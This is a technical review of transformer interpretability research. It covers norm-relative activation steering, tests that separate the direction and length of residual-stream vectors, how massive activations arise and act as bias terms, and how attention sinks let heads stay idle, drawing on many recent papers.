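| 2 | 63.4° | 2.24 | 45% |

The last column shows how much adding the vector weakens what was already in the stream. When the added vector is as long as the stream, the existing contents reach the next layer at 71% of their former strength. Some of the resulting change in behaviour may come from this weakening rather than from the vector's direction.

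Ordinary activation patching needs no correction for the norm, because it inserts a value that the model produced at that layer. A correction may be necessary when the activation comes from a different layer or model. It can also matter in mean ablation, because activations that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the average has a smaller norm than the activations it replaces.

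### Reporting an intervention relative to the local norm

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream as it runs. In a common method, contrastive activation addition, the vector is the average difference between activations on answers that show a behaviour and on answers that show its opposite. Researchers usually report the coefficient by which they multiplied the vector. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that the same coefficient can produce interventions of different sizes, depending on the vector's length and the model. It proposes scaling the vector to length 1 and multiplying it by a fixed fraction of the residual norm.

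Researchers compute this fraction in different ways. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses the average norm at the layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / r, where r is the average of ‖x‖ over tokens in unsteered runs

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the size of the steering vector to a fraction of each token's own norm, trying fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At a given fraction, a vector perpendicular to the tokens' activations rotates them all by the same angle, whereas scaling by the layer's average norm would rotate activations with large norms less than those with small ones.

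*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) scales its vectors to the length of the average activation, which is smaller than the average length of the activations. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 10 have an average length of 10, but their average is a vector of length 7.1. An intervention of "one times the norm" can therefore differ considerably in size depending on which of the two lengths is used.

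First tokens can also distort the layer average, because their norms are often exceptionally large. One first token with a norm of 3,000 among 99 tokens with a norm of 50 raises the average to about 80, but leaves the median at 50. A paper on steering should state the layer, the tokens steered, the fraction η and how the researchers calculated the norm. The median angle is also worth reporting, because it accounts for any part of the vector that lies along the stream.

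Matching vector lengths also provides a useful control. Raj steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the learned vectors with random vectors of the same length. The learned vectors were much more effective, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the change in behaviour. Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts, so Raj added a second control that matched vectors by how far they shifted the model's predictions outside the target behaviour.

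### Separating a change of direction from a change of length

Ordinary steering changes the stream's direction and its length together. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, set the two independently:

new stream = β ‖x‖ (γ s + √(1 − γ²) p)

Here s is the unit vector in the steering direction, and p is the unit vector along the part of x perpendicular to s. γ is the cosine of the angle between the new stream and s, and β is the factor that multiplies the stream's length. With β = 1, the formula rotates the stream without changing its length.

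They tested this at three-quarters depth in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering for truthfulness, sentiment and low toxicity. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8 (a loss about 0.6 lower). Scores for the steered behaviour varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the values of β. The angle mostly determined the behaviour, and the length affected how well the model predicted text.

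Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector gives the model more capacity for other information. Another explanation is based on normalization, which removes the vector's length before the next layer reads it. That layer gets the same input whatever β is, so any benefit must come from how later outputs add to the stream. If the stream starts out roughly perpendicular to s, turning it to γ = 0.7 at constant length shrinks its original content to 71% of its size, while later layers still write at their usual scale. Setting β to 1.2 restores that content to 86%, and plain addition leaves it at 100%.

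One result doesn't fit either account well. Restoring the original length after steering made little difference when the researchers used the same coefficient for every token, but it mattered when they forced every token to the same γ. A few tokens with exceptionally large norms could be responsible, because a fixed γ turns them as far as any other token, while a fixed vector barely turns them.

### Whether the length carries information

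Aparin and Gaintseva also trained linear classifiers (probes) to recognize the same concepts from activations. Probes given only the vector's direction did about as well as probes given the full vector, while probes given only its length did little better than chance. Length can still carry some information. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) could identify a word's part of speech in Pythia-410M 29.7% of the time from length alone, against 16.7% by chance, and 81.6% of the time from direction alone.

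Recent methods for reading confidence or errors from activations mostly don't rely on the norm, even though confidence is an obvious thing for it to encode. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) divides out the norm at middle layers before measuring confidence, and the resulting measure still predicts whether the answer is correct. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) also normalizes each layer's activation, then tracks how far the direction turns from one layer to the next. *Trust in One Round* (2026) uses the stability of the activations' whole path through the network. Nobody appears to have published an error detector that uses the residual norm alone.

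A model's hidden states may add little to error detection beyond what its output already provides. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from information available in the output, then added the model's hidden states. This raised the detector's AUROC, the probability of ranking a random error above a random correct answer, by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

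*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) gives a geometric reason to expect the norm to carry little information. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all random vectors with independent channels have almost the same length, so they differ mainly in direction. Guda measured norms in seven models on 40 prompts each and found standard deviations of 2.3% to 3.6% of the average. This spread is narrow, though two to three times what independent channels would produce.

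The prompts limit how general this result is. They came from a set of 14 short questions in 16 wordings each, and Guda measured only the last token, which in the sample prompts belongs to the phrase "Final answer:". *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found growing norms with large standard deviations on a million tokens of Wikipedia. Aparin and Gaintseva found fairly concentrated norms in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen, but much more variation in Gemma, even though they too compared last prompt tokens. The shell may be thin for similar tokens at one layer of some models, but it isn't safe to assume this for a whole text.

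Guda also suggests that normalization at every layer keeps the norm in check, but in a pre-norm model it leaves the stream itself unchanged.

### Causal tests of direction and length

A probe can't show whether the model uses the length, so several researchers have changed the length itself. Guda intervened at an early layer on a part of the stream that spans more than 99% of the stream's dimensions. One intervention shuffled that part's coordinates and flipped signs at random, which destroys the direction but preserves the length. The other halved the length.

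Shuffling changed the next-token distribution about 60 times as much as halving, measured by KL divergence. It left 6.1% of 64-token continuations unchanged, compared with 38.8% after halving, and it had the larger effect in all ten models. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of direction, because shuffling moves the vector about 2.8 times as far as halving does. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so distance alone might account for a factor of eight, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Size also mattered, since halving changed more than 60% of the continuations.

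Vardhan and Teja removed the difference in distance. To move a vector x by a distance δ, they either multiplied it by 1 ± δ/‖x‖ or turned it by

θ = arccos(1 − δ² / (2‖x‖²))

They did this at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where norms are typically between 15 and 25. With δ = 1, turning raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009. With δ = 5, the increases were 3.757 and 0.700.

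Subject–verb agreement gave the opposite result. The unmodified model preferred the grammatical sentence 89.5% of the time. At δ = 5, rescaling cut this to 69.1%, while turning cut it only to 87.9%. Vardhan and Teja conclude that the length helps with syntax, and they report that it correlates weakly (0.14) with a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. Oddly, though, turning almost doubled the model's loss, from 4.1 to 7.9, but barely affected its agreement judgments, so the syntax result needs replication before anyone builds on it.

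The loss result does not hold for every model either. Turning was also more harmful than rescaling in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, but in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small rescalings did about five times as much damage as turns of the same distance. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains the difference. Vector length could also explain it, since the same δ is a proportionally larger change to a shorter vector. Repeating the test with a fixed δ/‖x‖ would help distinguish these explanations.

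For a particular behaviour, an analyst can take two runs with streams x and y at the same layer and token, and exchange only one property at a time:

length only: x becomes ‖y‖ · x / ‖x‖

direction only: x becomes ‖x‖ · y / ‖y‖

If swapping the norms doesn't change the answer but swapping the directions does, the behaviour doesn't depend on the difference in norm at that point. The swap has to happen before the last layer writes its output, because the final normalization cancels any later change in norm.

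The normalization denominator can matter even when rescaling the whole residual stream changes nothing, so a negative result from this test does not justify freezing the denominator. Entropy neurons, for example, change the stream's direction as well as increasing its norm, so the model's confidence can depend on their effect on the denominator.

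## Finding massive activations and tracing their source

At most tokens, thousands of channels contribute to the norm of the residual stream, but at a few tokens almost all of it comes from two or three. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic description of these very large values, called massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the largest reached about 2,600, while the median activation magnitude in the same layer was 0.2. A short sentence produced roughly 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four were massive.

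The few massive activations largely determine the normalization denominator at their tokens, and therefore what later layers can read there. A circuit analysis that involves the first token needs to locate these activations and identify which layers produce them.

### Detecting them

By the usual rule, an activation is massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same layer. To apply it, Sun and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens and recorded the median and the three largest values after every layer. It helps to store the token and channel of each large value too, because the channels stay the same from text to text while the tokens follow a pattern that differs between models:

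| Model | Channels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" |

Averaging each channel over all tokens would find the wrong channels. Llama 2 7B has 10 channels with fairly large values at many tokens, and Llama 2 13B has 25, but none of these channels has massive activations.

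The start token and the number format can also affect the result. The 2024 study mostly ran models without a special start token, although most models expect one. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models with and without one, and found that it mattered a great deal in the Gemma family. Gemma 3 had to be run in 32-bit precision because its activations exceed the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, about 65,500. The study found no massive activations at all in OLMo-2-7B.

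### Locating the layers that write and cancel them

At a given token, the value of a spike channel c after block n is

x_c(n) = e_c + Σ u_c(j), with j running over the attention and MLP blocks up to n

where e_c is the embedding's value in that channel and u_c(j) is what block j adds to it. Listing the terms at a spike token shows which blocks are responsible.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models and found that they rise, plateau and then fall. (Shangwen Sun led this study, and Mingjie Sun led the one from 2024. A later version is titled *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*.) One or two early blocks write the extreme values. The middle blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values hardly change. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by writing values of about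 the same size with the opposite sign.

| Model | Layers | Written by | Cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP 2 | MLP 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP 4 | MLP 39, attention 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs 4 and 5 | MLP 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP 5 | MLPs 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP 7 | MLPs 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP 7 | attention 40 |

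In other models, massive activations have no single source. They build up gradually in Phi-2 and OPT, and Owen and colleagues found that they grow in several steps in Falcon-2-11B.

### Massive activations as bias terms

A bias term is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. Mingjie Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations act as bias terms. In Llama 2 7B, the largest one averaged 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left the model's accuracy on five benchmarks at 68.9%. Setting them to zero reduced it to 36.8%, even though this changed no more than four numbers in one layer. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

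Owen and colleagues repeated the test on more models, always at the layer where massive activations first appear. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
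| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their averages works in every model, which supports comparing them to a bias. Models vary widely in whether they need that bias. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which ones do, though removing the activations tended to do more damage in models where the values rise abruptly, stay flat and fall abruptly. This may be because, in models where the activations grow in several steps, later layers can write them again after they are zeroed. Zeroing them after every layer would test this.

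Zero ablation at a spike token can break a model in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. Mean ablation of the spike channels is much safer.

The bias also reaches other tokens through attention. If C is the set of spike tokens, the output of a head at token i splits into

Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ (j in C) + Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ (j not in C)

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the first sum is nearly the same at every token i, so it acts like a constant that the head adds everywhere. When they trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit version of this constant, an extra learned key and value in each head, the model developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues report that this remedy doesn't work in every model.

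### The MLP as a quadratic amplifier

Llama and Qwen models use a type of MLP called SwiGLU, which takes two linear readings of its input and multiplies them together:

MLP(x̂) = (SiLU(x̂W_gate) ⊙ x̂W_up) W_down,  SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. At spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, it changed its inputs so little that Shangwen Sun and colleagues leave it out of their derivation. Every neuron's activation is then a product of two linear functions of x̂, and channel k of the output is

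MLP(x̂)ₖ ≈ x̂ Sₖ x̂ᵀ

where the matrix Sₖ depends only on the weights. For most channels, Sₖ has no dominant eigenvalue. For the spike channels, one eigenvalue λₖ is far larger than the rest. Writing s for its eigenvector, with length 1,

MLP(x̂)ₖ ≈ λₖ (x̂ · s)² = λₖ · d · cos²(x̂, s)

The last step uses the fact that RMSNorm gives x̂ a length of √d once its learned scale has moved into the weights. (The paper prints this step with √d and an unsquared cosine, which must be a slip.)

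With 4,096 channels, a random vector has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096 with the trigger direction s, so the output is about λₖ. A vector at 60 degrees to s is only partly aligned with it, but its squared cosine is 1/4, so the output is 1,024 λₖ, about a thousand times larger.

All spike channels in a model share nearly the same s, so they spike together. The ratios between their values stay fixed because each value is λₖ times the same number. Matrices this large occur only in the blocks that write or cancel massive activations, so an analyst can look for them in the weights without running any text. In Llama 3 8B, the largest matrices belong to channels 788, 1384 and 4062, the same channels that spike when the model runs.

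### Why the first token spikes

Shangwen Sun and colleagues took seven models and placed every item in each model's vocabulary in first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items became spike tokens there, but they rarely did at later positions.

The causal mask explains how a model can recognize the first position at all. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1, whatever its query and key. The output of the attention layer is then

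x̂₁ · Σ W_V(h) W_O(h), with h running over the heads

which is the same fixed linear map in every text. According to the paper, the early attention layers use this map to turn the first token's vector towards s, and the MLP does the rest. A fixed map alone would not be enough, because different words enter it as different vectors. Training must also have produced a map that sends almost all of them towards s. To check this in a particular model, an analyst can measure the cosine with s before and after each early attention layer.

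The exceptions were mostly characters from scripts that seldom occur in the training data. Their embeddings are still close to their random starting values.

Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations in a similar way. Their embeddings align with the learned scale of RMSNorm, so they are unusually large after normalization. Many early heads then attend from each of these tokens mainly to the token itself, which is nearly what happens at the first token, since it can attend only to itself.

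### How normalization makes spike tokens alike

Take a token with 4,096 channels, two of them at 1,000 and the rest at 1 or −1. With the learned scale set to 1, the RMSNorm denominator is

√((2 × 1,000² + 4,094 × 1²) / 4,096) ≈ 22.1

The next layer's input is about 45 in the two spike channels and ±0.045 in all the others. At an ordinary token with every channel at 1 or −1, the denominator is 1 and the values don't change. Normalization has therefore shrunk the spike token's non-spike channels by a factor of 22. The spikes also come out at a moderate size, since no channel can exceed √4,096 = 64 after RMSNorm.

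A second spike token with the same two spikes but unrelated values elsewhere would have a cosine similarity of 2,000,000 / 2,004,094 ≈ 0.998 with the first, so the next layer would get almost the same input from both. Shangwen Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where spike tokens had varied directions before the MLP in layer 2 and nearly identical ones after it.

Massive activations can make activation patching results misleading. A patch to the first token's ordinary channels may have no effect in the middle layers, because normalization shrinks the change before any layer reads it. But the content is still in the residual stream, and layers read it at normal strength again once a late layer cancels the massive activations. A null result in the middle of the network therefore doesn't show that the model has discarded the information.

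The nearly constant vector also gives attention heads something fixed to attend to. A spike token's key is approximately a weighted sum of two or three rows of W_K, one for each spike channel, and barely changes from text to text. In heads with an attention sink, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match other keys.

### Training models without massive activations

To find out what produces spikes and sinks, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. They report training each model on 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings of 5,000 steps with 2 million tokens per step give only 10 billion.

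They measured perplexity, the largest activation (the spike size) and the sink ratio. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives, on average, more than 30% of the attention.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with query–key norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
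| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm to the output of each block, which limits how much the block can write to the residual stream. The query–key version also normalizes the attention input for queries and keys but not for values. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a squashing function that acts on each channel separately, so a large value in one channel cannot shrink the others.

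All three alternatives made the spikes much smaller, while the sink ratio stayed about the same or rose. Attention sinks therefore don't require massive activations. Perplexity didn't get worse, though the paper gives only one result per design and doesn't estimate the variation between runs.

Two of the remaining spikes are above 100, so they could count as massive under the usual rule, depending on the median. Output normalization doesn't reliably prevent massive activations in released models either. OLMo-2 uses it and shows no massive activations, but Owen and colleagues cite work that traced Gemma 3's enormous values to the output normalization.

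Like the GPT-2 models retrained without normalization, these runs show only what a model can learn to work without. Llama 2 7B still fails when a researcher removes its massive activations.

The other runs changed the MLP, the attention heads or the training procedure:

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
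| MLP replaced by one linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| MLPs replaced by attention | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The quadratic amplifier in SwiGLU explains how Llama models produce massive activations, but not why transformers in general have them. A GELU MLP never multiplies two projections of its input, yet its spikes are almost as large as SwiGLU's. With linear layers or attention alone, the spikes built up over several layers and stayed smaller.

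Sinks nearly disappeared with small heads, which have few dimensions in which to keep the sink's key apart from the others. They also became rare when each head had a gate that could reduce its output depending on the input, which suggests that sinks normally reduce a head's output in a similar way. In both cases, the spikes shrank too. In the last two rows, sinks also became less common, but the spikes were much larger.

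### A single emergence layer

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that massive activations arise in exactly one layer of each model. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the first token's values are concentrated in channels with a large learned scale in the RMSNorm before the MLP. The MLP then amplifies the result.

They removed each part of that layer in turn. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activations were smaller but still present. Without the MLP, large values still emerged in the middle layers and then faded. Some other layer must have written those values, so this second result is hard to reconcile with a single source.

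Both groups trace the massive activations in Qwen3-8B to layer 7. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shi and colleagues name only layer 4, while Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that layers 4 and 5 both contribute. Shi and colleagues also report, without explaining why, that massive activations appear again in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs in the last two layers cancel the spikes by writing equally large values, and those in Qwen3-4B probably do the same.

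### A single gating channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger for massive activations to one channel of the MLP's normalized input, which is channel 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, this channel had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude.

To test it, they fed the MLP random vectors and moved the largest value in each to a chosen channel. Massive activations appeared when they chose channel 894 and not when they chose channel 0 or 1742. The explanation is again quadratic. If the gating channel has a large value x, the output is approximately

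x² · Σ αⱼωⱼ, with j running over the neurons

where ωⱼ is the direction that neuron j writes to and αⱼ depends on how strongly its two readings respond to the gating channel. For channel 894, a single neuron accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared α values, and the direction it writes to is concentrated in the spike channels.

You can easily repeat the search by running random five-token sequences through the model and finding the MLP whose output at the first token has a value above 100 and more than ten times the median. The gating channel is the one where that MLP's average inputs at the first and second tokens differ most.

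Mao and colleagues say that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. They mean the derivation by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, and specifically its assumption that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged at spike tokens. They compared the values before and after SiLU, where a cosine and a length ratio both close to 1 would support the assumption:

| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Cosine | Length ratio |
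|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

By their reading, only Llama 2 7B passes, and it is the model on which Shangwen Sun and colleagues based their derivation. The objection is correct for the MLP's neurons taken together, but only a few of them produce the spike, and SiLU has to leave only those few unchanged. The formula from Mao and colleagues implies that it does, since a neuron's output can grow with x² only if SiLU leaves its first reading unchanged.

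The accounts may be more similar than they look, because a single channel is a special case of a trigger direction where s points almost entirely along that channel. The large learned scale in RMSNorm that Shi and colleagues describe could make one channel stand out. Comparing s with channel 310 in Llama 2 7B would show whether the first two accounts describe the same thing.

One of Mao and colleagues' own experiments suggests that other channels contribute. They overwrote channel 894 at the first token and measured the share of the next layer's attention that this token received. The share was 0.89 at the channel's normal value of 8.8 and stayed there for every value down to −2.5. It fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. If this channel alone controlled the spike, and the spike produced the sink, setting the channel to zero should have weakened the sink. They show the MLP's output only at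 +25 and −25, so it isn't clear whether the spike survived at zero.

The reported layer numbers also conflict. Mao and colleagues place the source in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 of its instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning might have moved the source, or the two groups' criteria might identify different events. Analysts should run the search on the exact model they are studying.

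### Whether spikes cause sinks or sinks cause spikes

Shi and colleagues regard attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose the reverse, with the cause in the backward pass of training. The gradient at a token's value vector is

∇vⱼ = Σ aᵢⱼ gᵢ, with i running over token j and all later tokens

where gᵢ is the gradient at the head's output for token i. A token that receives attention from everywhere therefore also receives gradient from everywhere. In the models they measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

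RMSNorm can weaken this gradient. When it passes a gradient back to the residual stream, it multiplies its length by at most

max|γ| / rms(x)

In the example with two channels at 1,000, this limit is 1/22 of the limit for an ordinary token. On this account, massive activations develop because they reduce how much of the sink's oversized gradient reaches the rest of the network.

To test this, Chen, Lin and Yao trained models with up to 1 billion parameters in which each value vector v becomes

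v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned constant. Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, so this mainly reduces the gradient at the sink. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The sinks remained and the spikes shrank considerably.

The formula changes the forward pass as well as the gradients, so a control experiment kept the ordinary forward values and changed only the gradients. Spikes shrank by a similar amount, and most sinks again remained. This is strong evidence that gradients influence how large spikes become, at least in a small Llama-style model. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that sinks generally depend on spikes.

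Both directions could still be right, since sinks may drive the growth of spikes during training and spikes may then maintain the sinks in the finished model. The drop from 0.89 to 0.46 in Llama 3.2 1B fits the second possibility. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) proposes instead that the two work together to stop tokens from mixing too much.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues think that spikes and sinks occur together mainly because of pre-norm, and that spikes serve chiefly to influence queries and keys. Their evidence for the second claim is that spikes almost vanished in the run with query–key norm. But that design also leaves the values unnormalized, so a long residual vector no longer weakens the gradient that comes back through them. The gradient account would therefore also predict smaller spikes in that run.

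In their run that counted the loss only from position 1,024 onwards, sinks became rare but spikes grew tenfold. This seems to be better evidence against the gradient account, because rarer sinks should have reduced the gradient at the first token. However, they measured sinks on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to make predictions that early in a text. If its heads attend heavily to the first token from position 1,024 onwards, the result fits the gradient account. Measuring attention at those positions would settle the question.

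## Deciding whether an attention sink is idle or doing work

Many heads in a typical language model give most of their attention to the first token. Sinks and massive activations usually fall on the same tokens, but sinks also form in models whose activations stay small, so they need a separate explanation. Whether an analyst can leave a head with a sink out of a circuit depends on what the sink token's value vector adds to the head's output, and on whether the head sometimes attends elsewhere.

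### Counting sinks

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed a definition that many later studies have adopted. For one head and a text of T tokens, they average the attention that token k receives from itself and from every later token:

αₖ = (1 / (T − k + 1)) Σ aᵢₖ, with i running from k to T

A head has a sink at token k if αₖ exceeds a threshold ε, and a model's sink rate at that token is the share of its heads with a sink there. With ε = 0.3 and T = 64, the sink rate at the first token was 77% in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B.

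Rates can only be compared at the same text length, because they tend to fall as texts get longer. Part of this drop comes from the formula. The first token can attend only to itself, so that weight is always 1, and the second can attend to only two tokens. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 7.4% of its attention over 64 tokens, but only 0.4% over 2,048.

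Gu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose ε, and the choice can reverse a comparison. The table gives sink rates for four models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens:

| Design | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.1% | 22.7% |
| Training loss ignores the prediction made at the start token | 50.6% | 38.8% |
| 16 channels reserved for the first token | 71–72% | 61–62% |
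| Gate on the output of attention | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The second model has slightly fewer sinks than the standard model at the lower threshold, but far more at the higher threshold. A paper that reports a sink rate should therefore give it at several thresholds.

The average also hides variation within a head. For example, a head might switch between two states, putting 0.9 of its attention on the first token at 30% of positions and 0.05 at the others. Its average is 0.305, so it counts as having a sink, while a head with a steady 0.29 does not.

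Sinks can also appear later in a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) flags any token whose residual-stream vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the start token. When DeepSeek-14B worked on competition mathematics, some tokens had ordinary vectors until layer 22, when their vectors came to closely resemble the start token's. Small base models had few or no such sinks.

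A head may also have idle attention that no sink measure picks up. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified the attention that the 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B give to tokens other than the sink. Twelve recognizable operations, such as attending to the previous token, accounted for 82.7% of it. The remaining 17.3% went to function words and similar tokens at least 65 positions back. The paper interprets these tokens as anchors that contribute nothing the head needs but keep the softmax denominator at its usual size.

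### How a sink lets a head do nothing

Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in 2023 and traced them to the softmax. As *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, the softmax has to assign attention somewhere even when no token matches the query well, and early tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. They found the effect while working on streaming, where a model discards old tokens to save memory. Performance collapsed once the first few tokens were discarded, according to *the curious case of the bos token*, a LessWrong forum post examining sinks in three small models.

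To see how a sink helps, split the head's output at token i into the part from the sink s and the part from everything else:

oᵢ = aᵢₛvₛ + (1 − aᵢₛ) rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, with their attention weights rescaled to sum to one. If vₛ is close to zero, the head can shrink its output to almost nothing by raising aᵢₛ. The formula also explains the collapse in streaming, because without the sink rᵢ gets a weight of one, which makes the output 20 times what the other tokens contributed when aᵢₛ was 0.95.

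A head could in principle do nothing in another way, by attending to several tokens whose value vectors cancel. This becomes impossible as attention concentrates on one token. If the output is to be no longer than δ, then

‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + (1 − aᵢₛ) ‖rᵢ‖) / aᵢₛ

so at aᵢₛ = 1 the sink's value can be no longer than δ itself. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) makes this argument and also trained a single head on a task that required it to suppress its output under certain conditions. In the runs it reports, training arrived at a sink with a value near zero, and not at cancellation.

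The amount of attention on the sink works as a gate on everything else. Writing sᵢₛ for the sink's score and Zᵢ for the sum of exp(sᵢⱼ) over the other tokens, the definition of softmax gives

1 − aᵢₛ = Zᵢ / (Zᵢ + exp(sᵢₛ)) = σ(log Zᵢ − sᵢₛ),  σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The gate opens when another token's score rises well above the sink's. Ordinary softmax attention with a zero-value sink is therefore already gated, even though the architecture has no explicit gate.

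*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax model needs a sink to solve a task that requires acting at a trigger token and doing nothing elsewhere. A one-layer model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on the start token at every position without a trigger. The result for deeper models is much weaker, because it shows only that at least one layer must do this at some such position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, can solve the task perfectly with no sink.

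### Evidence for a resting state

In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens in the layers after its massive activations appear. The token still gets high attention scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries. *the curious case of the bos token* reports similarly short keys and values in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small. It also reports that scaling the largest massive activation up slightly after normalization increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of head-position combinations from layer 4 onwards.

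The strongest evidence comes from small models that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch. These follow the Llama 2 design, with about 60 million parameters besides the embeddings, and learned from 5 billion tokens. Some versions gave every head something extra to attend to:

| Addition to the model | Sink rate at the added position | Sink rate at the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
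| Learned token before the text | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value in each head | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, with its value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

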